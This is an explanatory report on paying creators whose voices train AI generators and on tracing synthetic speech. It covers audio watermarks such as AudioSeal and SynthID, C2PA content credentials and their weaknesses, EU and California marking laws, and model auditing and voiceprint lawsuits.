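An unreliable score makes a creator's income unpredictable without tying it to her contribution. The researchers therefore propose setting the royalty rate at I ÷ α, where I is how well the score tracks her true contribution, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and α is how much she dislikes unpredictable income. If α is 2 and the score tracks her contribution perfectly, the royalty rate is 50%.

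To estimate I, they fine-tuned Stable Audio Open on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. They compared the measured effect of each omission on 200 outputs with the scores from two attribution methods. For the typical artist, the scores contained about a twentieth as much signal as noise, so I is roughly 0.05 and the rate is about 2.4%. At most one of the 22 artists had scores good enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that generates notes, no artist's scores were good enough.

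The two methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. A company could cancel a common factor by dividing a fixed sum among artists in proportion to their scores, but that wouldn't help artists whose scores were positive under one method and negative under the other.

In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' model, a company that simply maximises profit would choose a fixed fee even if the scores had no noise, because with royalties it would have to compensate creators for the risk. Royalties make sense only if the company, a regulator or the creators also want payment to reflect each creator's contribution. Many performers do want this, since a fixed fee doesn't grow when a product succeeds.

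Shared influence also complicates payment, because if a few recordings score highly for every output, their owners would collect part of every payment. Han, Liu and colleagues suggest that paying for this shared influence is closer to the general payment for training that some legal scholars have proposed than to a royalty on one output. Influence specific to particular outputs is no easier to base payments on, because for the simplest methods, about half of the 50 highest-scoring recordings changed when the researchers grouped the outputs by genre instead of by their scores.

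For voices, a more workable arrangement would pay a royalty each time a customer used a licensed voice, and a fixed fee to everyone in the pretraining data. The royalty would depend on the usage log instead of an estimate. The fixed fee would require only a list of the people whose recordings the company used, but even the company may not have that list if the clips are anonymous, as in Alania-2's corpus.

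## Watermarks that generators put in their outputs

A usage log can show who supplied a reference clip, but only if someone already knows which company's software produced the speech. Shen Anyu doesn't know this about the voice he heard at the pancake stall. An output watermark, a hidden signal that the generator adds, could help him find out.

### How AudioSeal adds and reads a mark

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a watermark designed to identify speech that comes straight from a generator. That is easier than detecting the watermark in the output of a model trained on marked clips. When Epple and colleagues trained a music generator on such clips, the watermark mostly disappeared.

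AudioSeal consists of two neural networks. The embedder takes a recording and produces a very faint sound of the same length, which the system adds to it:

marked sound = original + faint signal

The detector then gives each audio sample a score between 0 and 1, at 16,000 samples per second. A high score means the mark is probably present at that moment. If the average score across the clip is above a threshold, normally 0.5, the clip counts as marked.

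The two networks learn together from 4,500 hours of speech, in rounds of four steps:

1. The embedder marks a one-second clip.
2. The training program picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. It restores the original sound in some, puts silence or another recording in others, and leaves the rest alone, so that the detector learns where a mark starts and stops.
3. The program edits the clip, for example by adding noise or filtering it. It chooses most often the edits that the detector handles worst.
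4. The detector scores the clip, and the program adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes and make the signal harder to hear.

People rarely notice a quiet sound when a louder one is playing at the same time and at the same frequencies. Training therefore penalises the watermark most where it is loudest relative to the speech. Listeners rated watermarked recordings 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for the originals.

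Scoring every audio sample in a recording helps locate a cloned sentence that someone has inserted into a genuine interview. When one second of a ten-second clip was watermarked, the detector located that second almost exactly.

The embedder can also encode a 16-bit message, such as a code that identifies a version of a speech model. The detector estimates each bit at every sample, averages the estimates over the marked part, and picks the version on its list whose code differs from the decoded message in the fewest bits.

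### How long the message should be

Suppose that a detector reads 16 random bits from any unmarked clip. Each bit has an even chance of matching a given code, so the chance that all of them match is:

(1/2)¹⁶ = 1/65,536

A company that scanned a million unmarked clips for this code would get about 15 false matches. Each additional bit halves the number.

| Bits in the code | Chance that an unmarked clip matches | False matches in a million clips | In a billion clips |
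|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 3,900 | 3.9 million |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 15 | 15,000 |
| 24 | 1 in 17 million | 0.06 | 60 |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

Editing can flip some of the bits, so a company may want to accept near matches. Allowing one wrong bit out of 16 means accepting 17 messages instead of one, which gives 259 false matches in a million clips. With 32 bits, the company could allow up to four wrong bits and expect only about ten false matches.

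False matches also increase with the number of codes in use. A search for any of 1,000 different 16-bit codes would produce about 15,000 false matches in a million unmarked clips. If a company gave each customer a different code, it would run out after 65,536 customers, and every unmarked clip would then match one of them.

AudioSeal reduces this problem by checking for a mark before it reads the message. If the check lets through 0.1% of unmarked clips, AudioSeal reads a message from only 1,000 in a million. But it then picks the nearest code on its list however poor the match, so it would wrongly link each of those 1,000 clips to some version of the model. Rejecting matches with too many wrong bits would prevent most of these errors.

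Longer messages are harder to preserve because the embedder has to hide more information in the same sound. Even 16-bit messages were hard to recover after heavy editing. With 10,000 possible versions, San Roman and colleagues' system, AudioSeal, identified the right one for 56% of clips, averaged over a range of edits. It named the wrong version for 12% of the clips in which it detected a mark. These figures imply that it detected the mark in only about 64% of clips, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers' claim that AudioSeal can "almost perfectly" attribute edited audio to one of 1,000 models could therefore hold, at best, only for clips in which it detects a mark.

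### Marks added after generation and marks built in

Because AudioSeal works on finished audio, a company can add it to any generator and change the message for each clip. But marking is a separate step, so anyone running the software themselves can skip it.

A developer can also change the generator's weights so that its output already contains the mark, instead of adding the mark afterward. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) covers both AudioSeal, which adds a mark to existing audio, and a method that adapts an image generator so that all its pictures are marked. A code fixed in the weights can identify the model. To give each customer a different code, the developer would need either a separate version of the model for each customer or a generator that accepts the code as an input.

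Image watermarks are small changes to pixels that have to withstand cropping and resizing, while audio watermarks have to withstand trimming and changes of speed. In video, Google's SynthID marks the frames and the soundtrack separately. According to the trade site PPC Land, a check can therefore find a watermark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds and none in the picture. A cloned voice over genuine footage of a politician could produce this result, but so could a harmless AI-generated sound effect.

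### Who marks speech and who can check it

Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio since 2023, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, adopted SynthID in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). OpenAI began using it on 31 July for supported audio from ChatGPT and the OpenAI API, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026).

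ElevenLabs first watermarked speech generated by free users. Its *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* describes a plan to extend watermarking to all subscriptions and audio products during July. The company's audio from before June 2026 has no watermark, so checking for one can't help trace older clones.

A detector for one company's SynthID marks may not read another's. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector covers four companies, but not ElevenLabs, which *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists as a SynthID partner. The ElevenLabs detector can't read marks from Google, Nvidia or OpenAI.

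| Tool | Whose marks it finds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, within daily limits |
| ElevenLabs Audio Detector | ElevenLabs | Anyone with an ElevenLabs account, including a free one |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | The public |

Someone with a clip of unknown origin should therefore try at least the first two. If the ElevenLabs tool finds no watermark, it uses a classifier that estimates from the sound alone whether the speech is synthetic. The classifier's result is weaker evidence than a watermark. In San Roman and colleagues' tests, a classifier for a different speech generator wrongly flagged 11–19% of genuine recordings that the researchers had converted to a spectrogram and back.

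Companies have published little about how accurate the audio detectors are. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found no error rates for Google's public tool, although Google concedes that it can very rarely flag an unmarked file. Rijo cites an October 2025 test in which Google DeepMind evaluated SynthID-O, a version for images. SynthID-O detected 99.72% of marked images after the harshest edits at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Because the test used images, it is little evidence of accuracy on voices. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports a high detection rate and few false positives in the company's own tests, but gives no figures.

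Google's checking tools handle more than a million requests a day, so even a low error rate would matter. If most of the files were unmarked and 0.1% of those were wrongly flagged as watermarked, the tools would give nearly 1,000 wrong results a day.

### What survives compression, editing and re-recording

San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal in 2024 on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips. Most of the edits they made to the clips were harsher than those used in training.

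| Processing | Marked clips found | Unmarked clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 0% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | 98% | 1% |
| Playing 25% faster | 99% | 0% |
| Echo | 100% | 0% |
| White noise | 86% | 4% |
| Removing high frequencies | 99% | 0% |
| Removing low frequencies | 82% | 60% |

These results somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each edit. A company checking an unknown file doesn't know how it was edited, so it has to use one threshold for every file.

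In September 2026, *NeuMark* reported that AudioSeal still works well after ordinary processing but often fails after a neural codec has rebuilt the sound. The likely reason, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), is that the codec generates new sound instead of preserving the waveform that contained the mark. MusicGen's tokeniser had the same effect in Epple and colleagues' experiment. AudioSeal's good result with EnCodec in 2024 may reflect a mild setting.

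This can happen by accident, since many AI speech tools use such codecs. Someone who uses one of these tools to change a cloned voice's accent might remove the mark without knowing it was there. *NeuMark* presents a watermark designed to survive these codecs, and its developers ran the comparison themselves. They also found it hard to recover messages after speed changes with any of the methods they tested. A detector may still notice a mark in sped-up speech when it can't read the message.

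Re-recording damages audio in several ways at once. A passenger who records a station announcement on a phone also captures the loudspeaker's distortion, the building's echo and the crowd's noise. AudioSeal handled echo well, but it did worse with white noise and very badly when a filter removed low frequencies, which small loudspeakers reproduce poorly. The main experiments didn't include re-recording, although San Roman and colleagues cite DeAR, a 2023 watermark designed to survive it. Shen Anyu would therefore have a better chance of detecting a watermark in the stall owner's original file than in a street recording.

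Pictures have similar problems. Constantin mentions a Reuters investigation from July 2026 in which Meta's checking tool missed cropped versions of the company's own AI-generated pictures. OpenAI's *Content provenance* recommends checking the original file where possible, because screenshots, compression and cropping can weaken or erase a signal.

People can also remove marks deliberately. San Roman and colleagues found that this is much easier with a copy of the detector, and recommend that companies keep the detector's weights secret. Someone could instead add a mark to a genuine recording to make it look synthetic, which could help a public figure disown something he really said. Fletcher says that nobody can copy ElevenLabs' marks onto other audio, but offers no evidence.

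### What a mark can reveal about a person

A detected mark is good evidence that a particular company's system made or edited the file, but it doesn't show whether the system made the file or only edited it. A genuine recording that a narrator cleaned up with an AI editing tool might also contain a mark. In rare cases, the mark may have come from another model that was trained on marked files.

A watermark that identifies only the company behind a generator wouldn't have settled either of the main disputes described earlier. Gayanne Potter already knew that ReadSpeaker sold the Iona voice, and David Greene knew that Google made NotebookLM. Both wanted to know whose recordings were used to make the voice.

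A watermark could do more if its message pointed to a record. For example, a voice company could give each clip a random number and store it with the customer's account and the reference clip. A narrator could then ask the company or a court to look up a suspicious clip to find out whether the customer had uploaded her voice. After ten million clips, about 0.2% of unmarked recordings would match a stored 32-bit number by chance, compared with about one in 28 million for 48-bit numbers.

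Like other usage logs, the record wouldn't cover the model's training data, and it would contain private information about customers. In *SoK*, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) raise the same privacy objection to a different proposal, that companies keep copies of everything their models generate and compare suspicious files with them. A short entry for each clip would take less storage than a full copy but would still link customers to what they had made.

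Fletcher says that ElevenLabs can trace audio to the user who generated it and that every file has its own watermark pattern, but doesn't say whether the company uses the pattern for tracing. Members of the public can't use the detector to look up an account. OpenAI warns against inferring an account or an individual creator from the results of its checks.

### DualMark's attempt to include the training data

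Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *DualMark*, tried to make a generator's output reveal where its training data came from. They gave the model a seven-bit code and each source of training data another, then added both to the spectrogram of every training recording. Next, they fine-tuned AudioLDM, a diffusion model for sound, to reduce two errors at once:

total error = usual prediction error + 0.1 × error in reading the codes

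The second term was essential. When the researchers left it out, the detector did no better than guessing on the model's output.

The researchers used 1,000 music clips in ten genres and treated each genre as a separate source. With the smaller of two versions of AudioLDM, the detector recognised 94% of outputs as coming from the model and identified the correct source in 84%. With the larger version, the figures were 85% and 76%. AAC compression made little difference to the smaller version's results, but white noise reduced them to 78% and 60%. Sixteen listeners rated the smaller version's music 61 out of 100 with the watermark and 62 without it. For the larger version, the ratings were 60 and 64.

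The experiment doesn't show that the code in an output identifies the recordings that shaped it. Every training prompt named the genre, as in "This is a blues music piece", so the model could have learned to add the blues code whenever a prompt contained the word "blues". A better test would use two sources of blues and prompts that don't distinguish them, then check whether the codes agree with the results of retraining the model without each source.

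Yang and colleagues tested only music, so they did not show what would happen with voices if a user supplied a reference clip of someone outside the training data. The model might produce the code of a similar-sounding narrator, a mixture of several codes, or nothing readable. Seven bits can also distinguish only 128 sources, which is enough for the 110 speakers in VCTK, but the 19,969 speaker clusters behind Alania-2 would need 15 bits.

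DualMark depends even more on the developer's cooperation. The developer has to know where each recording came from, assign the codes honestly and fine-tune the model to reproduce them. A company that licensed recordings from several studios might do this to track how it used them, but one that took a narrator's audiobooks without permission would have no reason to give her a code. She would do better to mark the recordings herself before releasing them.

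### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run it on their own computer and easily skip the step that adds a watermark. When Yang and colleagues tested this, accuracy for AudioSeal and timbre watermarking fell from 91–97% to 50%, the same as guessing.

DualMark doesn't have this weakness, since its codes are part of what the model has learned. But someone with the weights can train the model further, as people routinely do to add new voices, and Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the codes remain after that. Zhao and colleagues point out that a company's records can't replace the watermark either, because the developer of an open model never sees what other people generate with it.

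CosyVoice2, XTTS-v2 and F5-TTS, the three models in Cai and colleagues' voice experiments, are all available to download. Anyone who wants to avoid a commercial service's watermark can therefore use one of them, even where the law requires companies to mark their output.

Failing to find a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a recording is genuine. Suppose that 40% of synthetic clips come from services whose marks a person can check, and that the detectors find 90% of those clips. The detectors would then catch 36% of all synthetic clips. If the person initially thought there was a 50% chance that a recording was synthetic, a negative result would lower that chance only to 39%.

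## Signed records of origin attached to files

A watermark has to fit inside the sound or picture, so it can hold only a short message. Content credentials are a separate record attached to the file, with room for dates, software names, editing steps and links to earlier files. If a synthetic advertisement came from a narrator's recording, the record could point to that recording. But the record is much easier to lose than a watermark.

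Most content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. C2PA has more than 500 members, according to *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026). The current version of the standard, 2.4, dates from April 2026.

### From a recording to an advertisement

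Suppose a narrator records a minute of speech, cuts out a cough and uploads the clip to a voice company as a reference. The company uses it to generate synthetic speech, and an advertising agency adds music. If every program involved supports C2PA, each one adds a signed record, called a manifest, to the file it produces.

The recording app first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One gives the time, the app's name and a source type, which here shows that a device captured the sound. Another contains a hash, a number that the app computes from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 256 bits long whatever the length of the recording, and changing a single bit of the recording gives a completely different hash.

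The app then computes a hash of each assertion, lists these hashes in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. This creates a chain:

recording → hash of recording → assertion → hash of assertion → claim → signature

Anyone can check the chain by recomputing the hashes. If a forger changes one word in the recording, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If he also replaces the hash in the assertion, the assertion no longer matches the hash in the claim. If he changes the claim too, the signature fails, and he can't make a new one in the app's name without the private key. The recording's hash leaves out some parts of the file, including the manifest, which can't contain its own hash.

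To check a signature, a program needs the signer's public key, which comes in a certificate. A certificate authority issues the certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a particular company. The program also checks whether it trusts that authority, because anyone can issue a certificate to themselves. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* gives an example in which the signature and all the hashes are valid but the certificate is untrusted.

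When the narrator cuts out the cough, her audio editor adds a second manifest. It lists the original recording as an "ingredient", the standard's word for a source file, and links to the original's manifest by its hash. It also describes the change as a human edit. A manifest can also record which part of a file changed. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives an example in which AI replaced a vocal phrase between seconds 68 and 72.

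The voice company's manifest records that the new speech was generated by AI and can identify the model. It can also list the narrator's clip and the script as ingredients with the relationship "inputTo", which covers anything fed into an AI model to make the file. If the clip has its own manifest, the company links to that too. Someone with the finished advertisement could then follow the links back to the narrator's original recording.

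| Stage | Likely signer | Main entry | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Maker of the app | A device captured this | Nothing |
| Edited clip | Maker of the audio editor | A person edited this | The recording |
| Synthetic speech | Voice company | AI created this | The edited clip and the script |
| Advertisement | Maker of the agency's software | Someone added music | The synthetic speech and the music |

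The link between the clip and the synthetic speech is the most useful one for tracing a likeness, but it is easy to leave out. C2PA's non-binding guidance recommends that companies record reference images and other inputs. If the clip has no manifest, perhaps because a stranger ripped it from a video, a checking program reports its provenance as unknown.

The start of the chain is often missing too, because most devices that sign what they capture are cameras. Leica released the first such consumer camera in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video.

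### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature with a trusted certificate is good evidence that the holder of a particular key signed the statements and that nobody has since changed the protected parts of the file. In the example, every key holder is a software company rather than the narrator.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature isn't evidence that the signed statements are true. A signature also can't reveal events that nobody recorded, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). If the voice company left the narrator's clip out of the record, its signature would still be valid.

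An accurate statement can also mislead. If someone played a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into the recording app, the app would correctly sign the result as sound captured by a microphone. Sony tries to prevent the equivalent trick with photographs by checking that the subject was three-dimensional and not a picture on a screen.

A signature doesn't prove consent either. The link to the narrator's clip would look the same whether she had uploaded it herself or a stranger had taken it from her website. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how much the audience trusts the signer.

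Even the narrower guarantees about the signer and the file have gaps. In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, published a security analysis of versions 2.2 to 2.4. They found several ways to mislead people who rely on the checks:

- **Stolen or misused keys.** A photographer got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid. Another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
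- **Dates.** The researchers replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. A narrator who wants to prove that her recording is older than a disputed voice would therefore need other evidence of the date.
- **Unprotected parts of the file.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location outside the part that the hash covers. The researchers changed the location, and a checking tool displayed the false one.
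- **Expiry.** An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence yet. Version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they report that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. None of the attacks they describe breaks the cryptography, so later versions could fix many of these problems.

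### Naming the performer and refusing training

The C2PA specification used to include ways to identify people and to state whether a file could be used for training. C2PA removed both in version 2.0. Another group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, now defines assertions for these purposes that people can add to a C2PA manifest.

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets someone prove that they control a digital identity and describe their role in making a file. The narrator could use it to sign her recording as the performer, in addition to the app's signature. An identity assertion from her in the finished advertisement as well would be good evidence that she had taken part.

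But a signer who proves control of an identity hasn't proved that the voice in the file is their own. A stranger could attach his own name to a recording taken from a narrator's audiobook. Usage logs have the same weakness.

The training assertion can cover more than training. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for software developers, lists the four older C2PA labels that this assertion replaced: data mining, AI training, generative AI training and AI inference. Inference means running a model that has already been trained, so that label seems the closest fit for a reference clip. A narrator who refused only training might leave her clips open to cloning.

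A refusal doesn't stop anyone from using the audio. No developer of a voice or image generator seems to have announced that it checks this assertion before training or keeps it with the recordings in its dataset. A developer who wanted to honour it would have to read it before cutting and converting the recordings, because those steps can discard the manifest. If the recordings came from social media, the manifest would probably already be gone.

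### Whether platforms keep the record

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test from October 2025. Reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had content credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video might not be real, in a description viewers had to click to see.

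Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran two larger audits of whether platforms label AI content. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

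| Platform | Share labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some failures began with the generator. Meta's AI tool didn't seem to add content credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta used a simpler tag instead. Instagram recognised the tag on some images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. Pinterest recognised the credentials on OpenAI's images but not those on Google's.

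Indicator's audits counted labels, so they don't show whether the full record survived. A platform could read the credentials, add an "AI-generated" label and then delete the links to the source files. The label wouldn't identify the person whose face or voice viewers saw or heard. All three tests used images or video, so they give no figures for standalone audio files.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

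A file may have no content credentials because its maker never added any, a platform removed them, or someone took a screenshot of it or converted it to another format. All of these happen to both genuine and synthetic files.

Suppose that 2% of genuine recordings and 3% of synthetic ones still have a record when they reach a listener. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that a recording was synthetic, finding no record would lower that chance only to 49.7%. The effect would be larger if almost all genuine recordings kept their records, but this is far from true today. Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, for instance, announced a trial of the technology on some of the British government's own content in October 2026. An official video without a record could therefore easily be genuine.

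OpenAI's image-checking tool likewise gives no definite result on whether OpenAI's software made an image if it finds neither credentials nor a watermark.

A missing record doesn't rule out that a voice company used the narrator's clip, since even a complete record might not list the clip.

### Recovering a record that has been removed

A watermark can help someone find a record that a platform has removed. In the example, this would take four steps:

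1. The voice company signs its manifest and stores a copy in an online database under a random number.
2. It hides the number in the synthetic speech as a watermark.
3. After a platform removes the manifest, a checking tool reads the number from the sound and retrieves the copy.
4. The tool checks the signature on the copy, and someone confirms that the copy belongs to this file.

Someone could copy the watermark from a genuine recording onto a clone, and the database would then return the genuine recording's manifest. If the platform has compressed the audio, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, so the tool can't automatically confirm that the manifest belongs to that file. For pictures, the manifest may include a small preview to compare with the file.

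The number also has to be long enough to give every manifest a different value. A popular voice service would soon run out of AudioSeal's 16-bit codes, because there are only 65,536 of them.

Young and colleagues nevertheless consider a signed manifest linked to a watermark the most promising combination, provided the company signs in a secure environment. They are less optimistic about ordinary offline cameras and recorders, whose owners may be able to tamper with the signing software. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* also notes that a disagreement between the watermark and the manifest can be useful. If the watermark indicates AI generation but the manifest describes a human recording, an investigator has a specific reason to look further.

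Someone can also search for a missing record with a fingerprint, which is a short summary of the sound or picture. The database computes one from the original file, and a checking tool computes another from the suspicious file. Unlike the hash in a manifest, a fingerprint should stay nearly the same after small edits. It also works on files without a watermark, as long as the original is in the database.

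But unrelated files can have similar fingerprints, so a search of a large database can return the wrong records, as can also happen with watermark codes. Young and colleagues recommend that people review possible matches by hand, and they don't consider fingerprints a way to get high-confidence results.

A fingerprint search could find another copy of the same advertisement, but it wouldn't connect the advertisement to the narrator's recordings, because the synthetic speech contains sentences she never recorded. Only the link in the voice company's manifest could connect the two.

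### The privacy cost

The details that make a record useful for tracing can also expose people. If the narrator signs everything under her own name, anyone can link her recordings, including any she would have preferred to release anonymously. Her clip's manifest might also contain the time, device and location, which could remain attached to the advertisement.

Users of the voice company face a similar risk, since a script may contain private information. C2PA recommends that companies get consent from whoever wrote a text prompt before including the prompt in a manifest. In the same guidance, C2PA doesn't recommend getting consent from the person in a reference image, although it warns that any input may contain personal data.

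C2PA's main remedy is redaction. Under version 2.3, a program that uses a file as an ingredient can remove an assertion from that file's earlier manifest. The program must record which assertion it removed, and it can't redact the list of actions or the hash that ties the manifest to the file.

Redaction can also hide the evidence that a narrator needs, because it can remove assertions that list ingredients. When the agency opens the synthetic speech to add music, its software could remove the link to the narrator's clip. A later investigator would see that an ingredient had been listed, but not whose recording it was.

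According to Golaszewski and colleagues, privacy concerns also led C2PA to make checks for revoked certificates optional, creating one of the security gaps. The only method C2PA permits is to query an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is checking. The researchers recommend downloading a complete list of revoked certificates instead, which reveals much less.

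### Legal duties to mark AI output

Governments have begun to require companies to mark what their generators produce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, as far as technically feasible, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered them. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that this duty would take effect in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A code of practice on how to comply was still in preparation then, and Google has since announced that it is signing it.

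California's AI Transparency Act goes further, because it also covers platforms and devices. These were its main duties as of January 2026, when the legislature was still considering amendments:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of AI generators | Add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, keep it where feasible, and let users inspect it |
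| January 2027 | Websites that host AI generators | Don't knowingly offer generators that leave out the disclosures |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders | Let users add provenance data to what they capture |

The platform duty addresses the problem the Washington Post found, and the rule for hosting websites could affect voice models that anyone can download. But the law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible, and Young and colleagues argue that current technology can't achieve this. They also worry that platforms will display unsigned data that anyone can edit, because such data also follows a widely adopted standard.

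Detection tools were still patchy in August 2026, when California's requirement to provide them was due to take effect. That month, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the detectors.

As Young and colleagues describe them, neither law requires a company to disclose whose voice or face it used. The EU's marking duty concerns whether AI made or altered the content. California's hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's version and the date, but it need not include the reference clip, the speakers in the training data or proof of consent. A voice company could therefore clone a narrator without her permission and still comply with the marking rules in both places. She would have to rely on other laws, such as the right of publicity in David Greene's case or the data protection law that Gayanne Potter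 turned to.

California's platform duty could still help her indirectly. If a voice company chose to list her clip in the manifest, a platform that kept the whole manifest would also keep the link to her recording.

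## What this implies for auditing models

The marking rules don't reveal whose voice a company used, so anyone who wants to know has to audit the model or get a court to open the company's records. How much an auditor can establish depends mainly on what the company lets her see.

### Four levels of access

| Access | Best evidence that a person's voice was used | Evidence that it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
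| Outputs only | A random code or data mark that she planted, a near-exact copy of a recording, or a high person-level score on a fine-tuned model | Almost none |
| Weights | The same, plus the model's error on her recordings | Weak, because training may leave no measurable trace |
| Dataset | The recordings themselves | Good for the files the developer hands over, if the search is thorough |
| Verified training records | The recordings, and proof that this model trained on them | Good, but only as far back as the records go |

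Access to a model's weights is of limited help to an auditor. Even with internal signals, Proboszcz and colleagues found few of AudioLDM2's training clips. An auditor also can't tell from the weights how the model would have behaved if it had been trained without the person's data.

With the dataset, an auditor can search for the recordings instead of inferring that they were there, but the search can also be difficult. ZONOS3-Mini's 6.1 million hours would make about 2.2 billion ten-second clips. If an auditor compared every clip with a narrator's voice, and the software wrongly matched 0.45% of them, the rate that Alania-2's developers estimate for their identity check, she would get about ten million false matches. A hundred hours of the narrator's audiobooks would supply at most 36,000 true ones. The auditor would do better to search file names, web addresses and transcripts first, then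 compare voices only in the recordings this search finds.

A developer could also hand over a cleaned copy of the dataset. Verified training records address this by tying the data to the finished weights, but they leave out whatever happened before the records begin. Complete records for Alania-2 would include the synthetic speech from VoxCPM2, but not the people whose recordings trained VoxCPM2.

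### Presence, absence and timing

One recognisable recording in a dataset shows that the developer had it. Proving that a person's voice is absent is harder, because someone has to account for every version of the dataset, every unlabelled clip and every earlier model that supplied weights or synthetic speech. Honest developers also face this problem, since they can't prove a voice was absent by pointing to a model's outputs.

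Random codes planted before publication are stronger evidence than tests devised afterwards. Similarly, a developer's records are more credible if they were finalized before anyone complained than if they were assembled later, because the developer couldn't have known which recordings to leave out.

### The Illinois lawsuits

Seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators are trying to get access to company records through lawsuits. Meisel (2026) reports in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* that they filed nine class actions in Chicago's federal court in one week of May 2026. The defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. According to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*, the Google case involves products including YouTube's automatic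 dubbing and NotebookLM's podcasts, the feature David Greene is suing over.

The plaintiffs rely mainly on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Act doesn't define "voiceprint", but the plaintiffs' lawyers describe it as a mathematical representation of a voice, a description that would fit an embedding.

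Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* against Meta (2026) shows how little the plaintiffs know about the training data. Philip Rogers, one of the seven plaintiffs, reported the news in Chicago for four decades. His lawyers argue that thousands of hours of his broadcasts match the kind of long, professionally produced, single-speaker audio that Meta's research describes. The broadcasts are on the kinds of platforms where AI companies collect audio, and Meta has refused to disclose its sources. From this, the lawyers allege "on information and belief" that Meta used his recordings, meaning that he believes it but has no direct knowledge.

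These facts suggest Meta had a reason to want Rogers's recordings and a way to get them. The same is true of thousands of other broadcasters' recordings. The chance that Meta used his depends on what share of such recordings it collected, which only Meta knows.

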